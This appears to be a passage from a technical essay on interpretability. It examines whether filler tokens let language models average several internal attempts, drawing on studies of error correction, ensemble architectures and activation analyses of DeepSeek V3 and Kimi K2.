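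f_i·x = a_i + Σ a_k·(f_i·f_k), summed over all k other than i

The first term is the signal, and the sum is interference from everything else in the activation.

For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has an overlap of −0.5. If only one is active, with strength 1, the readouts for the other two are −0.5, and the network can discard negative values. If two are active with strength 1, the readout for each is 0.5 instead of 1. Crowding therefore causes little error as long as few features are active together.

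In a model with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a typical overlap of 1/64. If a hundred other features are active with strength 1, their combined interference has a typical size of √100/64, or about 0.16. The interference depends on which other features are active, so it behaves like noise across different questions.

Averaging over positions would reduce this noise only if different irrelevant features were active at different positions. Interference can also be systematic. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), small networks arranged features that tend to occur together so that their overlaps helped to reconstruct the input. That kind of interference depends on the subject matter, which neighbouring positions usually share.

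### Evidence for error correction

A network that computes with overlapping features has to keep interference from building up over many layers. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) argues that such a network needs error correction, steps that suppress interference but preserve the features. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) looks for signs of error correction in real models.

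They took an activation from an early layer of Gemma 2 9B, rotated it towards a chosen direction without changing its length, and measured how far the activation in the second-to-last layer moved. Small rotations had almost no effect. They recorded the angle at which the effect passed a threshold. A smaller angle means the model is more sensitive to that direction. If the model corrects errors but preserves features, it should be more sensitive to a pure feature direction than to a blend of two feature directions.

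Nobody knows a language model's true features, so they needed candidates. They made 33 by subtracting the average activations for contrasting texts, such as "She ran home" from "He ran home", and tested 318 pairs. For each pair they fitted an exponent p to the blends that just reached the threshold:

(x/x₀)^p + (y/y₀)^p = 1

Here x and y are the amounts of the two directions in the blend, and x₀ and y₀ are the amounts needed when each acts alone. If p is 2, blends work as well as pure directions once the two scales match. If p is higher, an even blend needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large. The last column of the table applies this formula to the mean exponents.

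| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra push for an even blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting texts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6% |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split up activations | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4% |
| Directions chosen for their large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3% |
| Main axes of variation in the activations | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | under 1% |
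| Differences between randomly paired texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | under 1% |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | under 1% |

The effect is small but consistent. For contrasting texts, the mean exponent p stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across six models and many changes to the method. These values may be underestimates, because in a toy network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions but 2.3 to 2.6 for directions that were somewhat off.

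Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that the resistance to small rotations might reflect some other kind of robustness. In preliminary work, they also found directions with a high p that did not behave like features. And because they added the disturbances themselves, the results do not measure how much natural interference a model has or how much of it the model removes.

If models do correct errors in this way, an ensemble has less noise left to remove. The remaining errors might also be different in kind, because a correction step that removes small errors could turn large ones into definite mistakes. A vote would handle those better than an average.

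### Layers that oppose each other

Neighbouring layers also seem to correct each other. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's contribution partly opposed the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If two contributions with that similarity have equal length, the second cancels a fifth of the first. Layers further apart showed no such opposition on average.

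To test for a causal link, Patrawala and colleagues changed the size of one layer's contribution before the next layer read it. Doubling the contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing it often made the next layer add something in the same direction, especially early in the network. The next layer cancelled some directions almost completely but strengthened others by about half.

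Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer proposes several features and the next removes the unsuitable ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might propose "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might use the context to remove the first two. They did not test this idea. If they are right, the process is more like the best-of-N account of filler than a vote, because it rejects bad candidates rather than counting them.

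Layers are somewhat redundant too. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted layers or swapped adjacent ones, and the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token. We would expect this if several layers contributed to the same prediction, but also if many layers made only small changes.

### Correct and incorrect answers in the same pass

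A model can answer wrongly even when it has a good estimate somewhere in the network. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked 12 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how many times a letter appears in a word. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and most models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Yet probes on the last token of the word recovered the correct count with over 80% accuracy in most layers, including when the model answered wrongly.

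The researchers then used the logit lens to follow the candidate answers through the layers. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered 1, and on questions it got wrong, its final layer raised the probability of that default answer by about 30%. Llama 3.2 3B spread its answers almost evenly, and the corresponding increase was 7%. Datta and colleagues conclude that correct and incorrect answers coexist within a forward pass, and that the last layers often suppress the correct one. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions showed the same pattern.

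The evidence that the correct count was a serious candidate is weaker than the evidence for the default answer. A probe is trained on the correct counts, so it may compute them from spelling information that the model never turns into an answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy was also lower at the end of the prompt, where the model has to respond. One candidate depends on the letters and the other is a default, so they are not repeated attempts at counting. If they compete, the model fails because it gives the worse one too much weight, which could also happen in an ensemble across filler positions.

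Late layers can also correct errors. *Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) describes models that lean towards a wrong answer in the middle layers and recover the right one later.

### From heads to filler positions

The line-breaking study is good evidence that a model can combine several imperfect estimates within one position, but it does not show that models do the same across filler positions. Haiku's heads complement each other because their weights give them different offsets, whereas every dot in a row of filler passes through the same set of heads. Line breaks are also common in training text, so training favors learning to predict them, while long runs of filler before an answer are presumably rare.

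To change the count in the line-breaking study's "aluminum" prompt, Gurnee and colleagues edited the last two tokens, because the counts at both fed into the prediction. They set the earlier token's count six characters lower so that the two would agree. The model therefore appears to use related estimates from neighbouring positions, at least on ordinary text. The researchers did not test whether the second estimate makes the prediction more accurate, as it should if the two positions act as an ensemble.

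## Networks built to run an ensemble in one pass

Researchers have designed several networks to run an ensemble, most of them in a single pass. These networks can serve as a positive control for the filler hypothesis, because they certainly contain separate attempts and the way they combine them is known. Each design includes something that keeps the attempts from all making the same errors. Ordinary filler has no such feature, so an ensemble there is less likely but still possible.

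### Answer groups with blocked attention

The design closest to filler puts many attempts one after another in the same sequence. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Self-Ensemble* for multiple-choice questions, which language models answer less accurately when there are more options. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on QASC, a set of science questions, fell from 92% with two options to 73% with eight. When asked what a vehicle causes, it picked "air pollution" from four options but "negative feedback" from eight.

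On QASC, Self-Ensemble randomly splits each question's eight answer options into two groups of four and takes the model's probability for each option within its group. It repeats this with new random splits, averages each option's probability across the splits, and picks the option with the highest average. The 40 groups from 20 splits all follow the question in one sequence.

Two changes make each group behave like a separate prompt. The first is an attention mask, which sets some attention weights to zero. Suppose the question takes up positions 0 to 19 and each group has 30 tokens. A token in the second group would normally attend to the question, the whole first group, and the earlier part of its own group. The mask removes the first group from that list. For a position i and an earlier position j (or i itself), the rule is

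M_ij = 1 if j is in the question or in the same group as i, and 0 otherwise

The second change is to the position numbers. Both groups get positions 20 to 49, so the second group, which would otherwise have 50 to 79, also seems to come straight after the question. The last token of each group then gives the same probabilities as a separate run on just the question and that group.

Averaged over three test sets, the method raised accuracy by 6.3 points for Llama 3 8B, 7.1 for Qwen2 7B and 11.6 for Mistral 7B, with no training. Xu and colleagues also removed each change in turn on QASC:

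| Model | Standard prompt (%) | Self-Ensemble (%) | Without the mask (%) | Without renumbering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 73.2 | 80.7 | 19.2 | 67.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.8 | 66.3 | 18.6 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | 69.4 | 77.9 | 15.4 | 71.3 |

Without the mask, accuracy fell almost to the 12.5% expected from guessing. This may be partly because every group reuses the same option labels, so each label refers to many different options when the model can read all the groups.

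Averaging explains only part of the gains. Llama 3 8B scored 86% on versions of the same questions with only four options, so smaller groups could explain much of the improvement. Averaging must also contribute, because one group in each split lacks the right answer and the model still has to favour a wrong option there. Xu and colleagues did not report a comparison of one split with twenty, which would separate the two effects.

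### Streams with learned prefixes

Chen, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models*, trained models to use an ensemble. They run P copies of the input, called streams, through the same weights. Each stream has its own prefix, a set of learned keys and values that its tokens can attend to at every layer. The prefixes start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. The streams cannot read each other. At each token, a small network looks at all P outputs and gives each one a weight, with the weights adding up to one:

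combined output = w_1·f(x_1) + w_2·f(x_2) + … + w_P·f(x_P)

Early in training, this network tended to give nearly all the weight to a few streams, which kept the others from learning. Chen and colleagues therefore gave every stream a small minimum weight.

They trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in the ordinary way, then on 20 billion more with streams. On GSM8K, it scored 28.7% with one stream, 32.6% with two, 34.7% with four and 38.4% with eight. The average gain from eight streams was 7.3 points on mathematics but only 2.6 on general tasks. This fits the expectation that an ensemble helps more with unreliable calculation than with missing knowledge, though the score on MMLU, which tests knowledge, also rose by 6.6 points.

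Chen and colleagues derived a formula for the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, when all streams have equal weight:

loss = E + (A/N)^α · [ρ + (1−ρ)/P]

N is the number of parameters, E is the part of the loss that no model can avoid, and A and α are constants. The term in brackets is the averaging formula again, with ρ as the correlation between the streams' relative errors in their predicted probabilities. Chen and colleagues fitted this formula to their training runs and found ρ to be 0.89 for code and 0.90 for general text. At these values, eight streams are equivalent to only about 1.1 independent ones, and adding more streams could not raise that number much.

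A constant ρ does not quite fit the data. If ρ were constant, each doubling of the streams would bring half the gain of the one before. For a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on code, the predicted drops in loss were 0.023, 0.012 and 0.006, but the actual drops were 0.019, 0.013 and 0.011. Chen and colleagues got a better fit by treating P streams as equivalent to multiplying the number of parameters by 1 + k·ln P. For code, their k is 0.39, which makes eight streams equivalent to about 1.8 times as many parameters.

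The logarithmic law implies that the correlation ρ between the streams' errors falls from 0.91 with two streams to 0.88 with eight, perhaps because training can make the streams differ in more ways when there are more of them. These correlations are inferred from loss curves, not measured directly, and Chen and colleagues do not know whether the trend continues beyond eight streams.

Adding streams may not always lower the loss, even up to eight. In *BatchParScale*, Raaschou-Jensen, Kaya and Elliott (2026) trained small models of this design on simple stories and got a loss of 1.02 with four streams and 1.27 with eight, compared with 1.71 for an ordinary single-stream model. They suspect that the streams had become too similar or that the model was not using all of them. The gap between the single-stream and multi-stream models is far bigger than any Chen and colleagues found, so I would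 not read much into its size.

### Separate inputs and random sub-networks

In image recognition, Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020) trained a network to make several separate predictions with one set of weights, in *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*. The network takes several pictures at once and has one output for each. During training, the pictures are unrelated, so features of the first don't help classify the second. The network therefore learns to process them separately, and almost every internal unit responds to only one of the inputs. After training, every input receives the same picture, and the network averages its outputs.

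Giving the network three inputs raised its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, from 79.8% to 82.0% with almost no extra computation. An ensemble of four separately trained networks reached 82.7% with four times the computation. As a control, Havasi and colleagues trained a network with three outputs but a single shared input. Its outputs were nearly identical on every test picture, and it scored 79.5%, no better than an ordinary network. Having several outputs was therefore not enough to produce an ensemble.

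The sub-networks share the same limited set of weights, so each one got worse as more were added, and accuracy peaked with two to four. On ImageNet, a much larger set of pictures, Havasi and colleagues found that a standard network could not hold even two independent sub-networks. So they gave both inputs the same picture 60% of the time in training, which made the sub-networks less independent but raised accuracy from 76.1% to 77.5%.

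The method has helped less in transformers. In *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers*, Gabetni, Curci and colleagues (2025) tried it in an image transformer and found no gain on ImageNet and a gain of about half a point on CIFAR-100. An ensemble of three separately trained transformers gained about 1.5 points on each. Their own design merges three copies of a transformer, each with different attention heads removed. The better version of this design gained half a point on ImageNet and nothing on CIFAR-100.

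Random sub-networks are another source of variety. Hussain, Zaki and Subramanian (2023), in *The Information Pathways Hypothesis*, let each token attend to only a random selection of the others, ran the model several times with different selections, and averaged the predictions. The averaged predictions could match or beat the full model's, sometimes even when the model had been trained with ordinary attention. They conclude that a transformer is already an ensemble of such sub-networks, which attention merges into one.

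A more cautious reading is that transformers have many spare connections. Hussain and colleagues also trained a language model with only a quarter of its attention connections active for most of training, and it predicted text slightly better than one trained with all of them. Spare connections make a model robust, but they don't necessarily carry repeated estimates of the same quantity.

*Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation* (Fokoué, 2026) treats attention heads as an ensemble. Each head outputs a weighted average of values, which has the same form as the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, a statistical method for estimating a quantity from similar examples. If H heads estimate the same quantity and the layer averages them equally, the mean squared error is the variance given by the averaging formula plus the square of the heads' average bias. In Fokoué's model, heads that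 compare tokens along unrelated directions have uncorrelated errors, so the variance falls to 1/H of its value for one head.

This is pure theory about a single layer. It assumes that the examples are independent, which tokens in a text are not. It also assumes that all the heads estimate the same thing. The character-counting heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku come fairly close to that, but many heads probably have unrelated functions.

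### Voting over written solutions

The most familiar way to ensemble a language model's attempts works outside the network. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues describe the usual method as sampling several written solutions independently, then voting on, ranking or checking them. In a vote, the answer that most solutions reach wins.

The randomness here is explicit, because the software that picks each token uses fresh random numbers for each solution. One solution might start with algebra and another by trying small numbers, and the rest of each solution builds on its start. If the software always picked the most likely token, all the solutions would be the same and voting would be pointless.

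The solutions sampled for any one question are independent, but the vote settles on the answer the model reaches most often. If that answer is wrong, more samples only make the vote more certain to return it. Voting removes random variation between samples, including variation that the sampling itself introduced.

Running more attempts can lower accuracy if the model chooses badly between them. Chen and colleagues tried beam search, which keeps several of the most likely partial solutions as the model writes and then picks the finished one with the highest probability. On GSM8K, their ordinary model scored 28.7% with one solution, 29.3% with two and 22.5% with eight. They suggest that a model struggles to pick the right result without a strong checker. The best-of-N account of filler, in which the model keeps its best internal attempt, would face the same difficulty.

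### What ordinary filler lacks

| System | What makes the attempts differ | How the results combine |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Ensemble | Different groups of options, with attention blocked between them | Plain average |
| Parallel scaling | A learned prefix for each stream | Learned weights |
| Multi-input multi-output network | Unrelated inputs during training | Plain average |
| Random sub-networks | Random selection of attention connections | Plain average |
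| Voting on written solutions | Random choice of tokens | Count of answers |
| Ordinary filler | Position encodings and differing tokens | Attention, if the model has learned to use it this way |

Havasi and colleagues' control, whose three outputs shared an input and almost always agreed, is perhaps the network in this section most like filler. The comparison understates a little how much filler positions could differ, because the control's outputs shared every layer except the last. Each filler position goes through all the layers separately, which gives small differences more room to grow.

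The only obvious sources of such differences are the tokens and their position encodings. Varying the tokens does not seem to matter much, since identical dots helped Claude Opus 4.5 about as much as lorem ipsum did. If filler produces an ensemble in that model, most of the differences probably come from the position encodings.

Self-Ensemble gives some reason to doubt that different position numbers add a useful kind of variety among the attempts. Accuracy on QASC was 7 to 13 points lower when the groups kept their true position numbers than when they were renumbered. Keeping the true numbers made the attempts differ more, but those far from the question were presumably worse, and averaging did not make up for it. The models were small and fairly old, so newer ones may handle the distance better.

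Filler positions can also read earlier filler, so a mistake at one position can spread to later ones. But contact between attempts is not always harmful. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues let streams exchange information at a few selected positions, and the loss with four streams fell slightly, from 1.02 to 1.01. When they added the same mechanism to an existing language model, a stream that lacked a fact could rarely get it from another.

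Parallel scaling offers the best evidence that small differences between streams could be enough for an ensemble. When Chen and colleagues replaced the prefixes with small stream-specific changes to the weights, the loss hardly changed. It depended mainly on the number of streams. But they trained their models to make good use of the combined output, and the fitted correlation between the streams' errors was still about 0.9. I expect filler positions without such training to share at least as much of their error, although nobody has measured the two on the same task.

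An ensemble could account for the size of the uplift even if its members were highly correlated. Eight streams worth only 1.1 independent ones, judged by loss, still added almost ten points on GSM8K, more than filler added to Opus 4.5's score on competition problems. The pattern of growth fits an ensemble less well. The GSM8K score rose by 3.9, 2.1 and 3.7 points with successive doublings of the streams, whereas Opus 4.5's arithmetic had almost stopped improving by five copies of the problem.

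## What filler positions hold in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2

When DeepSeek V3 adds two atomic numbers over a row of dots, the first number appears at early positions, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. Brauer and colleagues read these values from the model's activations, which outsiders cannot do with the closed models that Greenblatt tested. The order suggests that different positions do different parts of the work. Each number also appears at a dozen or more positions, so there is some redundancy, but nobody has measured whether the errors at those positions are independent.

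### Four tasks and their uplift

DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters and Kimi K2 has about a trillion. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can record what happens at every layer.

One of the test questions asks for the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon. The model has to retrieve 74 and 6 and add them to get 80. The prompt contains five solved examples with filler, then the question, the filler and the word "Answer:", and the model must reply with a number at once. Brauer and colleagues used four kinds of question, all with clear intermediate values:

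| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler (%) | Kimi K2, without → with filler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a given number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54 → 72 | – |
| Two facts | Tungsten plus carbon | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Letter of a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| System of equations | ab = 51; da = 2ab − 21; what is 3da − 79? | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

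The equations include extra variables that do not affect the answer, and Kimi K2 got easier equations. Solving the equations requires no outside knowledge. For the one-fact task, the researchers kept only facts that the model could usually state when asked directly, so missing knowledge should explain few errors there.

The equations showed the largest gain, as would be expected if an ensemble helps most with unreliable calculation. Splitting the steps across positions could also explain that gain, because the equations have the most steps.

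DeepSeek V3's small gain on two facts is the net result of larger changes in both directions. With counting filler, 135 of 1,500 answers changed from wrong to right, and the reported p-value implies that roughly 85 changed from right to wrong. An ensemble could cause some of those losses by averaging out errors that happened to produce the right answer, but filler may also just disrupt the model on some questions.

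On the one-fact task, dots, counting and the alphabet helped DeepSeek V3 about equally. Its accuracy was about ten points lower when the counting or alphabet sequences were scrambled, although they supplied similar numbers of positions. Accuracy therefore depends on more than the number of positions.

Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in writing, also benefited from filler when the researchers suppressed its written reasoning. Its score rose from 39% to 48% on two-fact questions and from 31% to 46% on equations. Filler also helped when the model wrote it itself. Among the 71% of replies that followed the required format, accuracy on the equations was 29% with no filler, 39% with 25 dots and 46% with a count to 25.

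The effect does not appear in every model or on every task. Qwen 3 480B gained four points on the letters task and nothing on addition. Baherwani and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 gained from counting filler on multiplication but not on multi-step arithmetic.

### A relay from question to filler to answer

Brauer and colleagues first measured attention in DeepSeek V3, averaging over 100 one-fact questions. Between 70% and 90% of the attention from the answer position goes to the instructions and solved examples, leaving about a fifth for everything else. When the prompt has no filler, the question gets at most 15.8% of the answer position's attention, in layer 40. Adding filler cuts the question's share to 3% or 4%, while the filler itself gets 13% with ten dots or 18% with a hundred.

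In the middle layers, the filler positions in turn give 5% to 12% of their attention to the question. Late filler positions also give about a fifth of their attention to earlier ones. Brauer and colleagues describe the result as a relay from question to filler to answer, which replaces most of the direct connection between question and answer.

Average attention is weak evidence about how a model works. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) tested another supposed relay, through function words such as "the" and "of". Raising attention to those words by 16% to 24% did not produce the expected improvement in three of four models.

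The relay is also compatible with an ensemble, division of labour and re-reading, since all three require the filler to attend to the question and the answer to attend to the filler. The attention between filler positions matters more for the ensemble idea, because later positions could use it to copy earlier results instead of recomputing them.

### Where the numbers appear

Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and position to find out what the filler positions contain. They looked only at number tokens and counted how often the top-ranked one exactly matched the number they were looking for. In the tungsten question, those numbers would be 74, 6 and 80.

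For DeepSeek V3 with ten dots, the first number is clearest at the label "Filler:", just before the first dot. At layer 50 there, it ranks first among numbers in 79% of the questions the model answers correctly. The second number is clearest at a later dot, where it ranks first in 58% of those questions at layer 51. The sum is clearest at the answer position, where it ranks first in 89% at layer 59, nearly the end of the network. The general pattern is the same in Kimi K2, and also with longer rows of dots and counting filler.

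Without filler, the sum also appears at the answer position, but the two addends are fainter and less clearly separated. Filler may therefore help by giving each addend its own position, where the other interferes with it less. This benefit would come from dividing the work among positions and would not require repeated attempts.

The division is not strict. Some positions hold both addends, but on different questions or at different layers. When the researchers reran the model at higher precision, the best position for the second addend moved four places later, while the best positions for the first addend and the sum stayed the same. Such a large shift in a short row suggests that several positions hold the second addend about equally well.

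In a pure ensemble of the kind the reader on Redwood Research's blog imagined, many threads would each run the whole chain, so 80 should appear repeatedly along the filler. In the averaged pictures, it appears mainly at the end. This layout is closer to the division of labour in Long's essay, *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning*.

The results for the equations are more ambiguous. In the example from the table, the model has to go from 51 to 102, 81, 243 and finally 164. Without filler, these values appear one after another at the answer position, with earlier steps in earlier layers. With 25 dots, they appear in the same order across layers but are spread over the filler positions. When the model writes out its reasoning, each value appears just before the model writes it.

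Brauer and colleagues conclude that filler computation is more like the model's ordinary single pass, spread over more positions, than like written reasoning. An ensemble could produce this pattern if many dots each ran the whole pass, but so could dots that divided the steps among themselves. The pattern is an average over 500 questions, so it does not show which happens on any one question.

### Moving activations between questions

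A value can be readable at a position without affecting the answer, so Brauer and colleagues tested for an effect by running DeepSeek V3 on two questions, a donor and a target. At every layer, they replaced the target's attention keys and values at the filler positions with the donor's, and let the model answer the target question.

For example, the target question might be Mozart's age at death plus 93 (128), and the donor question the atomic number of silicon plus 93 (107). If the answer depends on what the filler holds, the transplant should make 107 more likely. Across 500 such pairs with a hundred dots, the donor's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidate next tokens. It became the model's answer in 13% of pairs.

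Sachan had foreseen a difficulty with this kind of test in *LLMs are mostly not helped by filler tokens*, where he noted that a model might just copy details of the question into the filler positions and solve the problem there. Swapping the activations would then change the answer even if the extra positions added no useful computation.

The equations partly address this. Brauer and colleagues chose 409 pairs with the same arithmetic but a different middle value, such as the 81 in the example. The model has to compute this value because the prompt does not state it. The transplant moved the donor's answer from 236th to 15th place. It changed the model's answer in 35% of pairs but produced the donor's answer in only 6%, so most changes just corrupted the result.

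Sachan's objection is still partly valid, because a transplant moves everything at a position, including any copied starting value. The lens shows little sign of such copies. The starting value is among the top five numbers in only 22% of the decoded lists for correct answers, compared with 95% for the middle value. But the lens may miss copies stored in other forms.

The most informative transplants tested the positions of the two addends separately. A prompt with 50 dots has 53 filler positions, including the label. Brauer and colleagues assigned a position to the first addend if that addend was the top number there, at one or more layers, in more than 15% of correctly answered questions. Twelve positions qualified for the first addend and 16 for the second, and the two sets could overlap.

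They then paired questions that differed in only one addend. The donor for tungsten plus carbon might be iron plus carbon, whose answer is 32. The table shows how many places the donor's answer rose from its starting rank of about 90, and how often it replaced the model's answer.

| Varied addend | Positions transplanted | Places gained | Full replacement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 53 | 70 | 7.4 |
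| First | 12 where it is readable | 65 | 4.4 |
| First | Other 41 | 12 | 0.0 |
| Second | All 53 | 58 | 2.8 |
| Second | 16 where it is readable | 49 | 1.1 |
| Second | Other 37 | 12 | 0.2 |

The 12 positions recover 93% of the first addend's effect, and the 16 positions recover 85% of the second's. This is strong evidence that the layout seen through the lens matters to the answer. It also limits the size of any ensemble, because the effect would be spread much more evenly if all 53 positions held equally useful attempts at both numbers.

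### Copies and independent attempts

The dozen positions for one addend don't count as a dozen attempts to retrieve it if they hold copies of one result. If the model looks up tungsten's atomic number once, at the "Filler:" label, and later positions read the result from there, they will all hold 74 when the lookup is right and the same wrong number when it is wrong. An independent attempt would have to repeat the lookup and be able to fail in a different way.

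Copies can still be useful, because a later component may read them more reliably than it reads a single instance. Let the original lookup have an error with variance s², which every copy inherits, and let each copy add its own independent error with variance t². The average of n copies then has an error variance of

s² + t²/n

Averaging shrinks only the second term, the copying error. If the lookup is typically off by 2 and copying by 1, a single copy has a typical error of 2.24, and averaging 12 copies reduces it only to 2.02. With 12 independent lookups of the same quality, the typical error would be 0.65. In the earlier averaging formula, the copies have an error correlation of 0.8, so 12 of them are equivalent to about 1.2 independent attempts.

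Fresh lookups may not be independent either, because every position uses the same weights. The researchers replaced all the relevant positions together, so the transplants do not distinguish between copies, repeated lookups with a shared error, and partly independent attempts.

Brauer and colleagues also did not replace one position at a time, so it is unclear whether any one of the dozen would be enough or whether each contributes a necessary part. The number of positions involved in a given question may also be well below 12, because the 15% threshold applies across questions, and a position can pass it even if the addend is unreadable there for most questions. When they used higher thresholds, fewer positions qualified and the transplants had less effect, which fits a number stored partly at many positions.

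### Decoding without an answer key

Making the lens heatmaps required knowing which numbers to look for, but Brauer and colleagues also built a procedure that needs neither that knowledge nor any training. It applies the logit lens at every filler position in the second half of the network, where the readings are more reliable. It then takes each token's probability and subtracts the token's average probability over all questions at the same layer and position. This removes tokens that always appear there, such as punctuation.

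The procedure then adds up each token's scores over all layers and positions and keeps the 50 tokens with the highest totals. Another language model, called the judge, receives this list without the original question and guesses which numbers or names were involved. In one example, the list contained "93", "5", "Neptune", "Np" and the Chinese word for boron, which point to neptunium (element 93) and boron (element 5).

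The table gives the share of correctly answered questions for which the procedure recovered the hidden values. For two-fact addition, both addends had to be among the top two guesses.

| Task and model | Top two tokens, no judge (%) | Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact, DeepSeek V3 | 85 | 89 | 94 |
| Two facts, DeepSeek V3 | 35 | 51 | 82 |
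| Two facts, Kimi K2 | 74 | 76 | 90 |
| Letter of a name, DeepSeek V3 | 67 | 86 | 93 |
| Letter of a name, Kimi K2 | 62 | 84 | 90 |
| Equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82 | 83 | 83 |

With the better judge, recovery ranges from 82% to 94%. To check whether the judge was guessing from its knowledge of typical questions, Brauer and colleagues also gave it lists from other questions. Its top-two accuracy on these shuffled lists was usually around 1%.

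Two further controls on two-fact addition tested what information the judge uses. When the researchers kept only the numbers, Sonnet's accuracy on DeepSeek V3 fell from 82% to 36%, about what the list gives without a judge. When they kept the words but replaced the true addends with random numbers, it fell to 39%. On Kimi K2, accuracy fell from 90% to 73% with only the numbers and to 28% with the random addends.

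Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge selects among numbers already on the list, with help from the surrounding words. That seems mostly right, but the 39% is not negligible. The judge could still name the addends quite often when neither was on the list, presumably because it knows the atomic number of an element whose name appears there. The 82% for DeepSeek V3 therefore measures how well an informed reader can reconstruct the calculation, and the figure without a judge better measures how clearly the numbers stand out.

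The procedure pools many positions, so it offers a weak test of the ensemble idea. If each dot gave a new noisy estimate of the same fact, pooling more dots should make the fact stand out more. The opposite happened in DeepSeek V3's one-fact task, where the fact was the top number in 66% of lists with ten dots but only 41% with a hundred, though it stayed in the top ten about 96% of the time. More dots did help in Kimi K2's two-fact task, where the two addends were the top two numbers in 65% of lists with ten dots and 77% with fifty.

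These trends provide little evidence about whether errors are independent. In the one-fact task, the number given in the question or the final sum often ranks above the fact, and extra positions may strengthen those numbers too. The lists also come only from questions that the model answered correctly.

Brauer and colleagues limit their claims to tasks that have discrete, nameable intermediate values and involve no attempt at concealment. The lens would miss computation in attention patterns or in directions that don't correspond to vocabulary tokens. Most of the internal analyses use models compressed to 4-bit weights, though the main two-fact results hold at higher precision. A different lens, which accounts for how later layers respond to an activation, found the same best positions.

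### Wrong answers that contain both addends

When the models fail at two-fact addition, they have usually retrieved both facts. Brauer and colleagues ran the decoding procedure on right and wrong answers with ten dots:

| Found in the decoded list | DeepSeek V3, right (%) | DeepSeek V3, wrong (%) | Kimi K2, right (%) | Kimi K2, wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both addends in top two numbers | 34 | 55 | 72 | 82 |
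| Correct sum in top two numbers | 22 | 2 | 11 | 1 |
| Correct sum in top ten numbers | 54 | 15 | 46 | 14 |

The addends are easier to find when the model answers incorrectly, probably because the correct sum does not push them out of the top places. Brauer and colleagues conclude that in these cases the models retrieve the facts but fail to combine them. Questions about capital cities are an exception. The city's name is harder to recover when the answer is wrong, so the retrieval itself seems to fail for some of those questions.

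This fits poorly with an ensemble account of two-fact addition. The visible redundancy is in the addends, which the model usually has even when it gets the answer wrong, while the step that fails shows little redundancy. More copies of 74 would not help much if the difficulty is in adding it to 6. They might still help if the lens can detect a number that is represented too weakly for the model to add.

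The results also don't show whether the model does the addition more than once. Brauer and colleagues looked for the correct sum, so a list without 80 could still contain 79, 81 or 90. The published scores would therefore look the same in three different cases. If the model made several attempts with separate errors, different wrong sums should appear at different positions. If the attempts shared an error, the same wrong sum would appear repeatedly. If the model never reached the addition, no plausible sum should appear.

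Some of the contrast between right and wrong answers is also unavoidable. If the correct sum is 80 and the model is about to answer 81, its last layers will hold 81, so the absence of 80 there does not by itself show why the model failed.

### How to measure the errors

No published analysis of these models reports whether errors at different filler positions are independent. The public data can't show this either, because the released lists combine all positions and cover only correct answers. Baherwani and colleagues trained probes on Qwen3-235B, but they first averaged the activations over the filler, so the probes can't compare positions. They also speculate that filler lets a model explore several candidate answers in one pass, but they have no direct evidence.

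The activations that Brauer and colleagues recorded should be enough for a first measurement. Two-fact addition is a suitable task, since DeepSeek V3 got 756 of 1,000 questions wrong with ten dots. For each question q, the logit lens would give an estimate e_p(q) of the sum at each filler position p, taken from a layer chosen on separate questions. The error is

d_p(q) = e_p(q) − correct sum

The error correlation ρ for positions p and r is then the correlation between d_p and d_r over all questions. The average ρ over pairs of positions would go into the formula for the effective number of attempts. With 12 positions, an average ρ of 0.9 would give 1.1 effective attempts, and an average of 0.1 would give 5.7.

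A trained probe would be risky because it could add 74 and 6 itself. The lens avoids this problem, but noise in its readings would make the positions look more independent than they are. Comparing readings from adjacent layers at the same position would roughly estimate that noise. Positions where no plausible sum appears should not count as attempts.

Some questions are harder than others, which makes all positions more likely to fail together. To see how errors vary within a single question, researchers could reorder the five solved examples many times. Reordering should not change the correct answer, but it would change the activations. Averaging across positions could then reduce the errors that vary separately, but not those that rise and fall together.

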